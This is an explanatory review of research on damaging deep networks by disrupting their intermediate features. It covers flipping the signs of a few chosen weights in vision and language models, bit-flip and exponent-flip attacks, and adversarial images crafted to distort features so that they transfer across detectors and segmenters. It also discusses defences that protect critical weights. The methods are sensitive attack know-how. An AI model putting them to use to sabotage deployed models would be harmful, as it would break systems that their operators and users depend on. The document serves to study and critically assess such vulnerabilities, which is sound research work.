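# Whether disrupting intermediate features is a general way to degrade deep networks across tasks

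## What it means to damage a network's features

A deep neural network for vision processes an image through a series of layers. The first layer receives the image's pixels, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces an answer, such as the name of an object. The numbers computed between the pixels and the answer are the network's *features*, also called its representation of the image.

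Engineers usually train one large vision network on many labelled photographs and reuse its features for other tasks, such as finding pedestrians or outlining tumours. Because so many systems rely on similar features, some researchers hold that damaging the features in one part of a network is a way to make it fail whatever the task. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, proposed this for damage caused by slightly altering the input images. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, report failures on several tasks after reversing the sign of one or two of a network's stored numbers. In other experiments, however, some networks lose almost no performance after far heavier damage, and some fail on one dataset but still work on another.

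### From a photograph to an answer

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A photograph of a dog, for example, enters the network as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 small filters across it, each with a 7 by 7 grid of stored numbers, or *weights*, for each colour. At every position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other acts as an edge detector, because it gives a large value where light fur meets a dark background. The network then reduces the results to 96 grids of 55 by 55 values, one for each filter. Each grid is called a feature map, and the filter that produces it is often called a unit.

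Later layers do the same to feature maps instead of pixels. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong values in these maps back to the image patterns that caused them. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole dogs in various poses in the fifth. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units with a large library of labelled visual concepts and found much the same order, with colours and textures dominating the early layers and more parts and objects in the late ones. By the end of the fifth layer, the dog image has become 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers, which the remaining layers turn into a probability for each class. Newer networks are larger but follow the same pattern. The one in *Window Detection In Facade Imagery* (2021) turns a 1,024 by 1,024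 pixel image into 2,048 maps of 32 by 32.

Zeiler and Fergus also kept their trained features, retrained only the final classifier on two other photograph collections, and beat the best published results on both. This kind of reuse is why researchers divide a network into a *backbone*, the large shared part that turns an image into features, and a *head*, the smaller part that turns features into an answer. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that gives several answers at once. A first stage proposes rectangular regions that may contain an object. For each region, the head then predicts a class, a more exact box, and a separate mask (a yes-or-no map of pixels) for every possible class. The system keeps only the mask for the predicted class.

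The same dog can lead to different outputs depending on the task. A classifier gives the word "dog", and an object detector gives the word and a box. Semantic segmentation gives a class to every pixel, but it can mark all the dog pixels correctly without showing how many dogs there are, as Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014) point out in *Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation*. Instance segmentation gives each dog its own mask.

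The border between backbone and head is partly a matter of convention. A nine-layer stage is part of the head in one version of Mask R-CNN and part of the backbone in another, so two studies of "backbone damage" may concern different layers. *Module* is a safer word because it covers any separable part, whether a layer, a block of layers, the backbone or a head. Most medical segmentation networks follow an encoder-decoder design, which *CSG-Mamba* (2026) traces to a network called U-Net. The encoder condenses the image into features, and the decoder builds a mask from them. Skip pathways often connect the two at several depths, which gives the decoder early features as well as late ones. Damage to a late layer may then leave some of the features the decoder uses intact.

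### How researchers score each task

For classification, the usual score is accuracy, the share of images that get the right label. Tasks with boxes or masks need a measure of overlap, usually *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area that the prediction and the truth share divided by the area that either covers. Suppose a dog fills 100 pixels and the predicted mask covers 80 of them plus 20 pixels of grass. The intersection is 80, the union is 120, and the IoU is 0.67. In semantic segmentation, researchers compute IoU for each class over all the pixels of a dataset, then average over the classes to get the mean IoU.

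Studies of medical images more often report Dice, which is twice the intersection divided by the sum of the two areas. For the same dog, that is 160/200, or 0.80. Dice ranks any two single masks in the same order as IoU but gives a higher number, except at 0 and 1. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (Kashyap, 2026) uses Dice for bowel polyps and skin lesions. Each pixel in these images is either target or background, so a fall in Dice means the network missed target pixels or included background pixels, not that it confused one kind of object with another.

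*Average precision* (AP), the score for detection and instance segmentation, is more involved. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out the steps:

1. Match each real object to at most one prediction. A match needs the right class and an IoU above a threshold, often 0.5. Every unmatched prediction, duplicates included, is a false positive.
2. Sort the predictions for a class from most to least confident. Going down the list, compute precision (the share of predictions so far that are matches) and recall (the share of real objects found so far).
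3. Plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. Average over classes.

On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, researchers repeat this for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and average again. Mask AP works the same way, but uses overlap between masks instead of boxes.

Because the first step requires the correct class, a perfect outline of the dog with the label "cat" earns nothing. It counts as a false positive among the cats and leaves the dog undetected, a double penalty that *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) also describes. Galil and colleagues show a damaged Mask R-CNN that still outlines a dog closely but gives it the wrong class. When box AP and mask AP both drop to nearly zero, the cause could therefore be a single failure of classification rather than the loss of two abilities. Bolya and colleagues designed their toolbox to separate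 such cases by correcting one type of error at a time and recording how much AP rises.

Galil and colleagues compare damage across tasks using the *relative reduction*, which is the drop in score divided by the original score. In one of their tests, a detector's box AP fell from 0.38 to 0.01, a relative reduction of 0.37/0.38, or about 97%.

Relative reductions put different tasks on one scale, but the comparison can mislead. A fall from 0.05 to 0.01 is an 80% loss, even though the score was already low. Relative reductions can also understate damage on tasks where guessing scores well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer of a scene classifier, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%. That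 is a relative reduction of only 34%, but guessing scores 50% on this test, so the network had lost nearly all of its ability to tell them apart. AP has no comparable floor and can fall to zero.

### Three ways of disrupting features

*Feature disruption* here means any change that makes a module's features differ from those it would normally compute. Researchers cause it by changing weights, editing activations, or altering the input image.

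The weights stay fixed after training, so changing one affects every image the network processes from then on. A *sign flip*, which reverses a weight's sign but keeps its size, is a very small edit of this kind. If an edit to the backbone ruins several tasks while the heads stay the same, those tasks evidently depended on the computation that the edit changed. The experiment does not show which aspect of the features mattered, because one weight in an early filter can change a feature map at every position, and every later layer then works on altered inputs. The edited network may also compute features that no photograph would produce in the intact one, so the result is only weak evidence of what an altered photograph could do.

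An activation is the value that a unit takes for a particular image, and researchers can overwrite it while the network runs. Bau and colleagues forced their chosen units to output zero, without overwriting the others or retraining the network. Kashyap removed fine spatial detail by splitting feature maps into their spatial frequencies, setting everything above a cutoff to zero and putting the maps back together. Of the three methods, overwriting activations gives the best control over where the change happens and what it consists of. However, the change is artificial, and a hardware fault or an altered photograph might never produce it.

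Kashyap's results also suggest that the methods are not interchangeable. He filtered the features of a convolutional network and, separately, the input image, at the same nominal cutoff. On polyp images, filtering the features reduced the Dice score to zero, while filtering the image lowered it by 20%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the feature filter acted at many stages and the image filter only at the start. Even so, a network that performs well on blurred images may still fail when its features are blurred.

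Altering the image is the oldest of the three methods in this literature. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would give it a wrong label. They found changes, called *adversarial perturbations*, that people can hardly see. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The contrast between *targeted* damage, placed where it should hurt most, and *random* damage of the same kind also applies to weights and units, and any claim about vulnerability needs figures for both.

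A wrong label does not prove that the features are damaged, however. *FDA* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial images can leave features useful for other tasks, while images computed to disrupt the features severely harm performance on those tasks. A *task-agnostic attack* computes such a perturbation from the backbone's features alone, without knowledge of the head or the task. Experiments with altered images can show that normal-looking images can produce harmful features. They can also test *transfer*, which is whether a perturbation made for one network or task works against another. They are poor at locating the fault, because the change to the pixels passes through every layer and the failure may not arise in the layer whose features the attacker chose to distort.

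With all three methods, a low score after disruption can mean either that information about the dog has gone or that it is still there in a form the later layers cannot use. Bau and colleagues (2017) mixed the 256 units of a layer by a random rotation, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of recognisable visual concepts among the units fell by 80%. The layer had lost no information, since a next layer that undid the rotation would give exactly the same answers as before, but an unchanged next layer would generally receive the wrong inputs. Retraining the head on the damaged features would help show whether the information is still there.

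### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The claim that disrupting features is a general way to degrade networks can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weak form, the *dependence claim*, is that tasks that share a module all suffer when it is badly damaged. A task that kept its score after heavy damage to a module it relies on would refute the claim, which is close to a truism. *FibeR-CNN* (2020) notes that in Mask R-CNN and its relatives, all the heads that predict an object's properties work on the same shared feature maps. These maps are the heads' only source of information about the image. If damage turned them into the same numbers for every photograph, a head would give the same answer every time, and its score would be worthless. No experiment is needed to establish this.

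The claim that badly damaging a network's features degrades a task could fail where the task uses only a few of the features or gets them by another path. In a 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 units in a layer that mattered for ski resorts and switched off the other 492. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%, but accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%. Most people would call that layer badly damaged. Defending the claim by saying the layer was not badly damaged *for that question* would make the claim true by definition, because "badly damaged" would then mean little more than "damaged so that the task suffers".

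The *small-damage claim*, the middle form, is that slight, well-placed damage to one module is enough to ruin performance across tasks and architectures. This could easily have been false, since a network with millions of weights might have had no weak points. A task or architecture on which even the best-placed slight damage does little would refute the claim as a general one. In practice the refutation can only be tentative, because a search that finds no weak point may have missed one. "Slight" is also hard to define. Changes to one weight, to twenty units and to the brightness of each pixel by a few levels can't be measured on a common scale, and a change that is tiny in the pixels may be large in the features.

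The strong form, the *common-cause claim*, is that one property of the disrupted features explains and predicts the loss on every task. The property might be the total size of the change, the spatial frequencies it removes, or its direction in feature space. Measuring this property in the backbone should make it possible to predict the loss for an untested head. The claim would be weakened if two disruptions had the same value of the property but very different effects, or if ranking losses by the property worked on one dataset but failed on another.

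The dispute concerns the small-damage and common-cause claims, either of which could be true without the other. Suppose that one flipped weight ruins a detector by scrambling its classes, and another ruins a segmenter by blurring its boundaries. Small damage would then be enough on both tasks, but the failures would have no common cause. Conversely, some property might predict losses very well in networks that only heavy damage can hurt. A list of tasks on which networks fail after slight damage is therefore direct evidence for the small-damage claim, but it is relevant to the common-cause claim only where the experimenters measured the features as well as the scores.

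## Evidence for a general mechanism from changing one or two weights

The strongest recent support for the small-damage claim comes from Galil and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026). They reversed the sign of a few stored weights in image classifiers, object detectors, instance segmenters and language models, and most of these networks failed. They chose large weights, mostly in the early layers, without using training images or searching by trial and error for the most damaging ones. If such a crude rule can locate weak points in most networks, weak points are probably common.

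### How one sign change spoils an edge filter

Galil and colleagues illustrate the damage with a Sobel filter, a classic filter that detects horizontal edges. Its rows of weights are (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1). On a uniform patch where every pixel is 1, the top row contributes −4 and the bottom row 4, so the output is 0. If the pixels above are dark (0) and those below are bright (1), only the bottom row contributes, and the output is 4.

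Flipping the sign of the bottom centre weight changes the bottom row to (1, −2, 1), which adds up to 0 instead of 4. The even patch now gives −4, and the edge gives 0, the value that used to mean "no edge". As long as the pixels within each row are equal, the output is −4 times the brightness of the top row. The filter now crudely measures brightness, but the later layers still use its output as a measure of edges.

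One might expect a second flip in the same filter to make things worse. Often it doesn't. Suppose the top centre weight changes sign too, so that the top row becomes (−1, 2, −1):

| Patch | Original filter | Bottom centre flipped | Both centres flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, all pixels 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Dark above, bright below | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright above, dark below | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The second flip restores the response to even patches but removes the one edge response that survived the first flip. Which effect matters more depends on the images. Each flip changes the output by −2 times the weight times its pixel, so the two together change it by −4(*x* − *y*), where *x* is the pixel under the bottom centre and *y* the one under the top centre. Nearby pixels in photographs are usually similar, so this difference is small. If pixel values vary around zero with a variance of 1, one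 flip causes a mean squared change of 16. If the two pixels also have a correlation of 0.9, the mean squared change from both flips is only 3.2.

The same thing happens in real networks. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in a filter that already had one reduced this loss to 47%, whereas a third flip in a different filter raised it to 94%. Galil and colleagues therefore allowed at most one flip per filter in convolutional networks.

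However, an example from Galil and colleagues suggests that a network can often cope with one badly distorted feature map. Their project page shows a flipped edge filter and describes its corrupted feature maps as spreading through the network and severely impairing recognition. In the paper, they use RegNetY-400MF for this picture, and that network lost only 0.8% of its ImageNet accuracy after one flip and 28% after three. The flip in the picture may not be the one that caused the 0.8% loss.

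### Results on image classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested 48 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used two versions of their method, both limited to the first ten layers. The size-only version picks the largest weights. The one-pass version also runs a single image of random noise through the network to estimate how strongly each weight affects the output.

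They report that ten flips cost 43 of the 48 networks more than 60% of their accuracy. Counting from their own per-model tables gives 42 for either version, a trivial difference. (Two rows in the size-only table, for EfficientNet-B6 and B7, contain only multiples of 0.5 and look like rounded estimates. Leaving them out changes little.)

The results for one or two flips are much more mixed than the headline examples suggest. With two size-only flips, nine of the 48 networks lost at least 90% of their accuracy, but fifteen lost less than 10%. Even ten flips would change a tiny fraction of a network's millions of weights, so this hardly weakens the small-damage claim. But only some networks, such as ViT-Tiny and the ShuffleNets, collapse after a single flip.

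The damage also doesn't grow steadily with the number of flips. Under the one-pass version, EfficientNet-B1 lost 99.7% of its accuracy after six flips but only 12.9% after seven, so the number of flips is a poor predictor of the loss on this network. Flips in different filters can evidently also partly cancel each other.

As a control, Galil and colleagues flipped signs at random. In many architectures, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but in sixteen networks they reduced it by at least half. That many flips changes about 0.4% of the weights in ResNet-50 but about 3% in the much smaller MobileNet-V2. Still, the very large gap between ten chosen flips and 100,000 random ones rules out the idea that networks are fragile everywhere.

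The control doesn't separate the effect of the chosen weights' size from that of their position, but a test on ShuffleNetV2 helps to do so. Its largest weights are in the late layers, so flipping the five largest in the whole network reduced accuracy by only 0.39%. Flipping the single largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. When Galil and colleagues restricted the choice to the first layer, one flip reduced accuracy by 59.5%. When they allowed the first two layers, the reduction was again 93.9%, so the more harmful weight must be in the second layer. Five flips in the last ten layers reduced accuracy by 0.17%.

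Weight size alone is therefore a poor guide, at least in this network. It is less clear whether size matters much once the position is fixed, because the study reports no random flips confined to the early layers of a vision network. Galil and colleagues support choosing large weights with an argument about the curvature of the error, and choosing early layers with a bound on amplification, but they offer the bound only as motivation.

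Across five families, Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's number of weights and how much accuracy it lost. After ten size-only flips, ResNet-18 lost 71% of its accuracy and the far larger ResNet-152 lost only 32%, but in the RegNetY family the smallest model lost 64% and the largest lost 99.5%. They also tested three architectures on photographs of textures, aircraft, food and cars, and report that five size-only flips removed at least 85% of the accuracy in every case.

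### The conflicting figures for ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is the study's most prominent example, but its figures need careful interpretation. According to the abstract, two sign flips reduce its accuracy by 99.8%. In a later comparison of networks with weights stored as 8-bit integers, one flip reduces ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.6% in one row and 99.4% in another.

Most of the confusion comes from the method having two versions. The 6.6% is from the size-only version, which looks only at the weights, and the 99.4% is from the one-pass version, which needs a pass through the network. The abstract's figure is also from the one-pass version, which removed 99.4% with one flip and 99.8% with two in the full-precision network as well. The abstract is therefore accurate, but it describes only the one-pass version.

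One remaining conflict is that eight size-only flips in ResNet-50 cause a 99.7% loss in the comparison but a 40.8% loss in the per-model table. The number format can't fully explain the difference, because a second comparison, labelled as full precision, also gives 99.7%. Perhaps the networks came from different training runs. Until this is resolved, the size-only result for ResNet-50 is best treated as uncertain and the one-pass result as solid.

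### What earlier experiments with flipped bits add

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, had already disabled networks with very few changes, but they used a search to choose them. Using a sample of images, they repeatedly flipped the stored bit that most increased the network's error. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

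Their networks stored weights as small integers. With 8-bit integers, a single bit flip can change a weight by at most roughly the size of the largest weight in its layer, so it can't create an enormous value. The collapse therefore came from a few changes of ordinary size in the right places, as with sign flips.

In the sign-flip study, ten flips chosen only by weight size left ResNet-18 with about 30% of its original accuracy, whereas thirteen flips chosen by the search left it with none. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different number formats. Still, ResNet-152's modest loss in the sign-flip study may only mean that choosing weights by size missed its weak points.

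Flipping a bit that sets a weight's scale, however, can greatly reduce accuracy. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers. They estimated that in nearly all of them, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable, meaning that flipping one bit in any of these weights could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. The damage came from the exponent, which sets the number's scale. A computer stores 0.15625 as 1.25 × 2⁻³, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns this into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. A weight that large produces activations that swamp all the others. Using an activation function that limits the size of activations reduced the share of vulnerable weights in one network, AlexNet, from 47% to 3%.

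An exponent flip changes only one bit but makes the weight enormously larger, so it is poor evidence that *slight* damage is enough to degrade a network. Sign flips are more interesting because they don't change the weight's magnitude.

Hong and colleagues argued that sign flips could not cause severe damage, since they change a typical weight by at most two. The 2026 results contradict this, but the two sets of experiments hardly overlap. Hong and colleagues flipped signs only in eight small networks for handwritten digits, where they tried every bit. In the networks for colour photographs they flipped only exponent bits, and for ImageNet only the highest exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights. Galil and colleagues later compared sign and exponent flips directly on eleven vision networks, using ten flips of each. Sign flips did more harm in six networks and exponent flips in four, with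 one tie, which is a weaker result than their summary that sign flips are typically worse.

### How concentrated the weakness is

If only a few weights are dangerous to flip, protecting them should protect the network. Galil and colleagues tested this by ranking weights with their own method, making the top-ranked ones impossible to flip, and then running Rakin and colleagues' search with up to ten flips. Without protection, ResNet-50 lost 94% of its accuracy on average. It lost 39% with about 250 weights protected, roughly 0.001% of the total, and 1.3% with 1% of weights protected.

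A vision transformer gave similar results, with losses of 82%, 41% and 0.2%. ResNet-18's losses were 89%, 59% and zero. Protecting 30 weights did nothing for MobileNet-V2, and the search still caused a 44% loss with 1% of its weights protected. Galil and colleagues say that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model they tried, which is wrong for MobileNet-V2.

This is good evidence of concentration because the two methods are independent. One uses mainly the size and position of weights, and the other measures errors on real images, but they largely agree on which weights matter. If the search could switch to other weights once the best ones were protected, the result also shows that most of these networks have few weak points outside the protected 1%. If it kept trying the protected weights, the result shows only that the two methods pick overlapping sets of weights.

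A second test used the sixteen networks that 100,000 random flips had badly damaged. Protecting the largest 1% of weights greatly reduced the damage, but protecting a random 20% barely helped. This fits the idea that random flips do harm when they hit a critical weight. In a network of three million weights, 100,000 random flips would hit about 1,000 of the 30,000 largest. Protecting a random 20% of the weights would still leave about 800 of those hits.

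### Language models

Galil and colleagues found similar weaknesses outside vision. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a language model that sends each fragment of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Two sign flips reduced its accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0% and made it repeat the same sentence over and over. With 27 random flips in the same early blocks, it still scored 70%. Other models needed more flips. Nemotron Nano 8B needed 17 under the one-pass version. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.3% after 30 size-only flips in its first five blocks, although 14 flips chosen from all its layers brought it to zero, so early layers are not the weak point in every network. The study also includes three text classifiers on three tasks, with average relative reductions of 70% to 83% over 10 to 100 flips. These reductions are strange because each task has only two possible answers. For BERT, one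 of the three classifiers, an 82% reduction on film reviews means that accuracy fell from 93% to about 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the figure is right, the network had mostly reversed its answers, and swapping them back would give 84% accuracy. The relative reduction would then indicate total failure even though the network had kept most of the information.

### Detection and instance segmentation

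The important evidence for the claim that the mechanism works across vision tasks comes from experiments on three networks using the COCO photographs. Galil and colleagues applied the size-only version to the backbone and left the heads untouched.

| Network | Score | Intact | One flip | Two flips | Relative reduction, one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | Box AP | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 97% |
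| | Mask AP | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | Box AP | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% |
| | Mask AP | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| YOLOv8-seg | Box AP | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 84% |
| | Mask AP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 78% |

The Mask R-CNN results clearly show that a tiny change in a backbone can ruin the output of the heads. The heads kept their original weights, so the fault must have reached them through the features.

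The evidence would be cleaner still with a control, but Galil and colleagues report no random flips for the COCO networks. Random flips did so little to most of the classifiers that one in a similar backbone would probably do little here too. But detectors may be more sensitive than classifiers, as one comparison in the study hints. One size-only flip reduced the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 6.7%, while one such flip in a ResNet-50 backbone reduced Mask R-CNN's box AP by 97%. The two backbones were trained differently, though, so the largest weight in one may be far more important than the largest in the other. AP is also a stricter measure than accuracy. The reported experiments can't separate these explanations, and random flips would have helped to do so.

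The mask AP of zero in the table also shows only that the damaged Mask R-CNN stopped producing correct labelled masks, not that it lost the ability to find and outline objects. In the one example picture from the damaged network, a dog is outlined well but misnamed, which earns no credit in the score. The network keeps only the mask for its predicted class, so the mask that fitted the dog was meant for some other class. The damaged features evidently still carried the animal's shape. One picture is not enough to tell how often Mask R-CNN fails in this way. Rescoring the damaged network without regard to class would settle this, as would the error breakdown that Bolya and colleagues developed.

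YOLOv8-seg failed differently on the same picture. It missed the dog and detected a bird on the dog's tail. If these examples are typical, one flipped weight can damage recognition in one network and detection in another. That fits the small-damage claim but is harder to reconcile with the common-cause claim, unless feature measurements show that the two failures are really the same. The study measures the scores and illustrates a few feature maps, but it doesn't relate the size or kind of feature change to the drop in performance on each task.

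The mask row for YOLOv8-seg is weak evidence because the intact network scored only 0.05, although its box AP was 0.33. Either its masks were already very poor or something went wrong in the scoring. Without this row, the only evidence on instance segmentation is from two versions of Mask R-CNN.

The study did not test flipping weights in semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel in images such as medical scans or street scenes, so it has no results for mean IoU or Dice. Other work on weight damage is often limited to classification. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes coordinated changes to filters, channels or layers as aiming to corrupt intermediate representations, but its experiments are on image classifiers.

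Galil and colleagues could ruin each of these networks with one flip, but they chose new weights for each network, so their results don't show that one flip can ruin every task. In each of the three COCO networks, the box and mask scores come from the same damaged backbone, but both scores require the right class. Hong and colleagues came closer to testing shared damage across tasks. They took the first ten layers of networks trained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained new final layers to recognise traffic signs or flowers. They then damaged weights one at a time in the original networks and in the new ones. Every weight in the frozen layers that was vulnerable in the original was also vulnerable in the network built on it, so someone could find the weak points without seeing the new task. Both new tasks were still classification, though, and the damage came from exponent flips, which turn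 a weight into a huge number. Neither study shows whether a single sign flip in a shared backbone would do the same to a classifier, a detector and a semantic segmenter.

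## Evidence for a general mechanism from images altered to distort features

The sign-flip experiments did not settle whether the same damage would ruin several tasks at once. Altered images can test this more directly, because researchers can compute a single perturbation, give the altered image to several heads or even several unrelated networks, and see which fail.

### Replacing the label with a distance

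An ordinary adversarial attack alters an image to raise the task's *loss*. A classifier's loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training works out how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack keeps the weights fixed, works out how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this many times, and after each step it pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than an agreed limit. The resulting perturbation depends on the correct label, the head and the definition of the loss, so attacking a classifier and attacking a detector require different computations.

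The same procedure can produce a feature-level perturbation by optimizing a different quantity. The search looks for an altered image *x*′, within the pixel limit, whose features *F*(*x*′) at a chosen layer are as far as possible from the clean image's features *F*(*x*). It uses the clean image's features instead of a label and does not use the layers after the chosen one. The two images start out identical, so the initial distance is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Naseer and colleagues therefore add random noise before the first step.

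This procedure does not check whether the later layers rely on the features it distorts. A large distance between the original and distorted features might therefore do little harm, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

### The first cross-task experiments, 2018 and 2019

In 2018, Naseer and colleagues proposed that altering an image to distort its features as much as possible should fool any deep network, whatever its task. They reasoned that networks trained on large photograph collections learn generic features, which is also why engineers can reuse those features. They altered images to maximize the squared difference between the clean and altered features at one middle layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, without changing any pixel by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels.

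They gave the altered images to eight other classifiers. The table compares the results with those of the most effective label-based attack they tested, also computed on VGG-16. The last three networks were trained partly on adversarial images.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | After label-based attack | After feature distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
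| Inception-v4 | 97.7% | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0% | 19.7% | 13.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Adv-v3 | 94.3% | 31.6% | 27.7% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 90.2% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 96.9% | 56.3% | 75.3% |

Feature distortion did more harm than the label-based attack to four of the five ordinary networks. The label-based attack did more harm to the fifth, VGG-19, which was the only close relative of the source network. It also did clearly more harm to two of the three networks with adversarial training.

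The choice of source network mattered at least as much as the choice of objective. When Naseer and colleagues computed a common label-based attack on any of three other networks, Inception-v4 kept 42% to 50% accuracy, but when they computed it on VGG-16, accuracy fell to 18.7%. They also say that Inception and ResNet networks do not provide enough distortion within the pixel limit for their own method to work. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because a general mechanism shouldn't need one particular source network.

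Outside classification, Naseer and colleagues tested the attack on one detector, RetinaNet, and one semantic segmenter, SegNet-Basic. RetinaNet's AP on COCO, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, fell from 53.8 to 5.2. SegNet-Basic's pixel accuracy on street scenes fell from 79.7% to 32.6%. With half the limit on pixel changes, AP fell to 22.8 and pixel accuracy to 52.5%. These are large losses, but the study doesn't compare them with the effects of a label-based attack or random noise on either task. It also doesn't report which backbone its RetinaNet used, though RetinaNet is usually built on a ResNet rather than VGG-16.

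Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) supplied the missing comparison in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. Like FDA, from the same year, their method works on features instead of labels, but it tries to flatten the feature map by lowering the standard deviation of the values in one middle layer. Lu and colleagues compare this to reducing a photograph's contrast until the objects in it are hard to make out.

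They support the idea with a simple model in which the network's score for the correct class is a sum of the features *a*, weighted by that class's weights *w*. A small step that reduces their standard deviation changes the score by an amount proportional to −Cov(*w*, *a*)/Std(*a*). If the weights are large where the features are large, the covariance is positive and the score falls.

The model does not fully explain wrong labels, however, because the scores for the wrong classes can fall too. If the weights for each class add up to zero and flattening halves every feature's distance from the average, every score also halves. Scores of 10 for "dog" and 6 for "cat" become 5 and 3, so the answer is still "dog". A wrong label requires uneven flattening, or some effect in the later layers that the model leaves out. The argument works better for detectors, which usually discard objects with low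 scores, and in the example pictures the attack does make objects vanish.

Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, with the same limit of 16 brightness levels, and tested them on five detectors and two segmenters. None of the detectors or segmenters uses any of those three networks as its backbone. The table gives the COCO results for perturbations computed on VGG-16, with 100 steps for every attack.

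| Target | Backbone | Score | Best label-based attack | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | AP | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | AP | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| SSD | MobileNet | AP | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | AP | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | AP | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepLabv3 | ResNet-101 | Mean IoU | 19.9 | 17.2 |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | Mean IoU | 16.2 | 12.9 |

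Averaged over all three sources and two datasets, dispersion reduction left the detectors with an AP of 12.8 and the segmenters with a mean IoU of 20.0. Lu and colleagues give 16.7 and 25.9 for the best label-based attacks, but those averages mix 20-step and 100-step runs, while every run of their own method used 100 steps. Counting only the 100-step runs gives about 14.7 and 23.3, which cuts the advantage roughly in half. They also report no clean scores for these seven networks, so readers cannot compute relative reductions.

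The label-based results are arguably more interesting than the comparison between methods, because they show that perturbations can cause harm across tasks without being designed to distort features. These perturbations were computed from an image classifier's loss, yet they left RetinaNet with an AP of 5.8 and Faster R-CNN with 4.0. A perturbation built to change a classifier's label must also change the classifier's features, apparently in a way that harms detectors too.

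Using a source model from the same architecture family as the target helped surprisingly little. Five of the seven targets have ResNet backbones, but ResNet-152 was a better source than VGG-16 for only two of them on COCO, and only by 0.2 points. It was clearly worse for both segmenters. VGG-16 was the best source overall, reducing the detectors' AP to an average of 9.8, compared with 11.1 for ResNet-152 and 17.5 for Inception-v3.

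Lu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-recognition services from Google, using 100 images for each and treating each service's answers on clean images as correct. With perturbations from VGG-16, 23% of image labels stayed the same, object detection had an AP of 32.9, and 4.1% of words were read correctly. With the better label-based attack, the figures were 39%, 36.5 and about 16%, so the advantage on object detection was small. The label-based attacks again ran for only 20 steps.

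### One frozen backbone, several tasks

Engineers often build on a *vision foundation model*, a large backbone that its developers train once and release for general use. Many keep it *frozen* and train only a new head for their task. Several heads can then use exactly the same features, which makes this the cleanest setting for testing whether one disruption harms several tasks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 such backbones from seven families, with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights.

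All 18 are vision transformers, which produce a list of numbers for each patch of an image, called a patch token, and another for the whole image, called the class token. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations from the patch tokens, the class token, or both.

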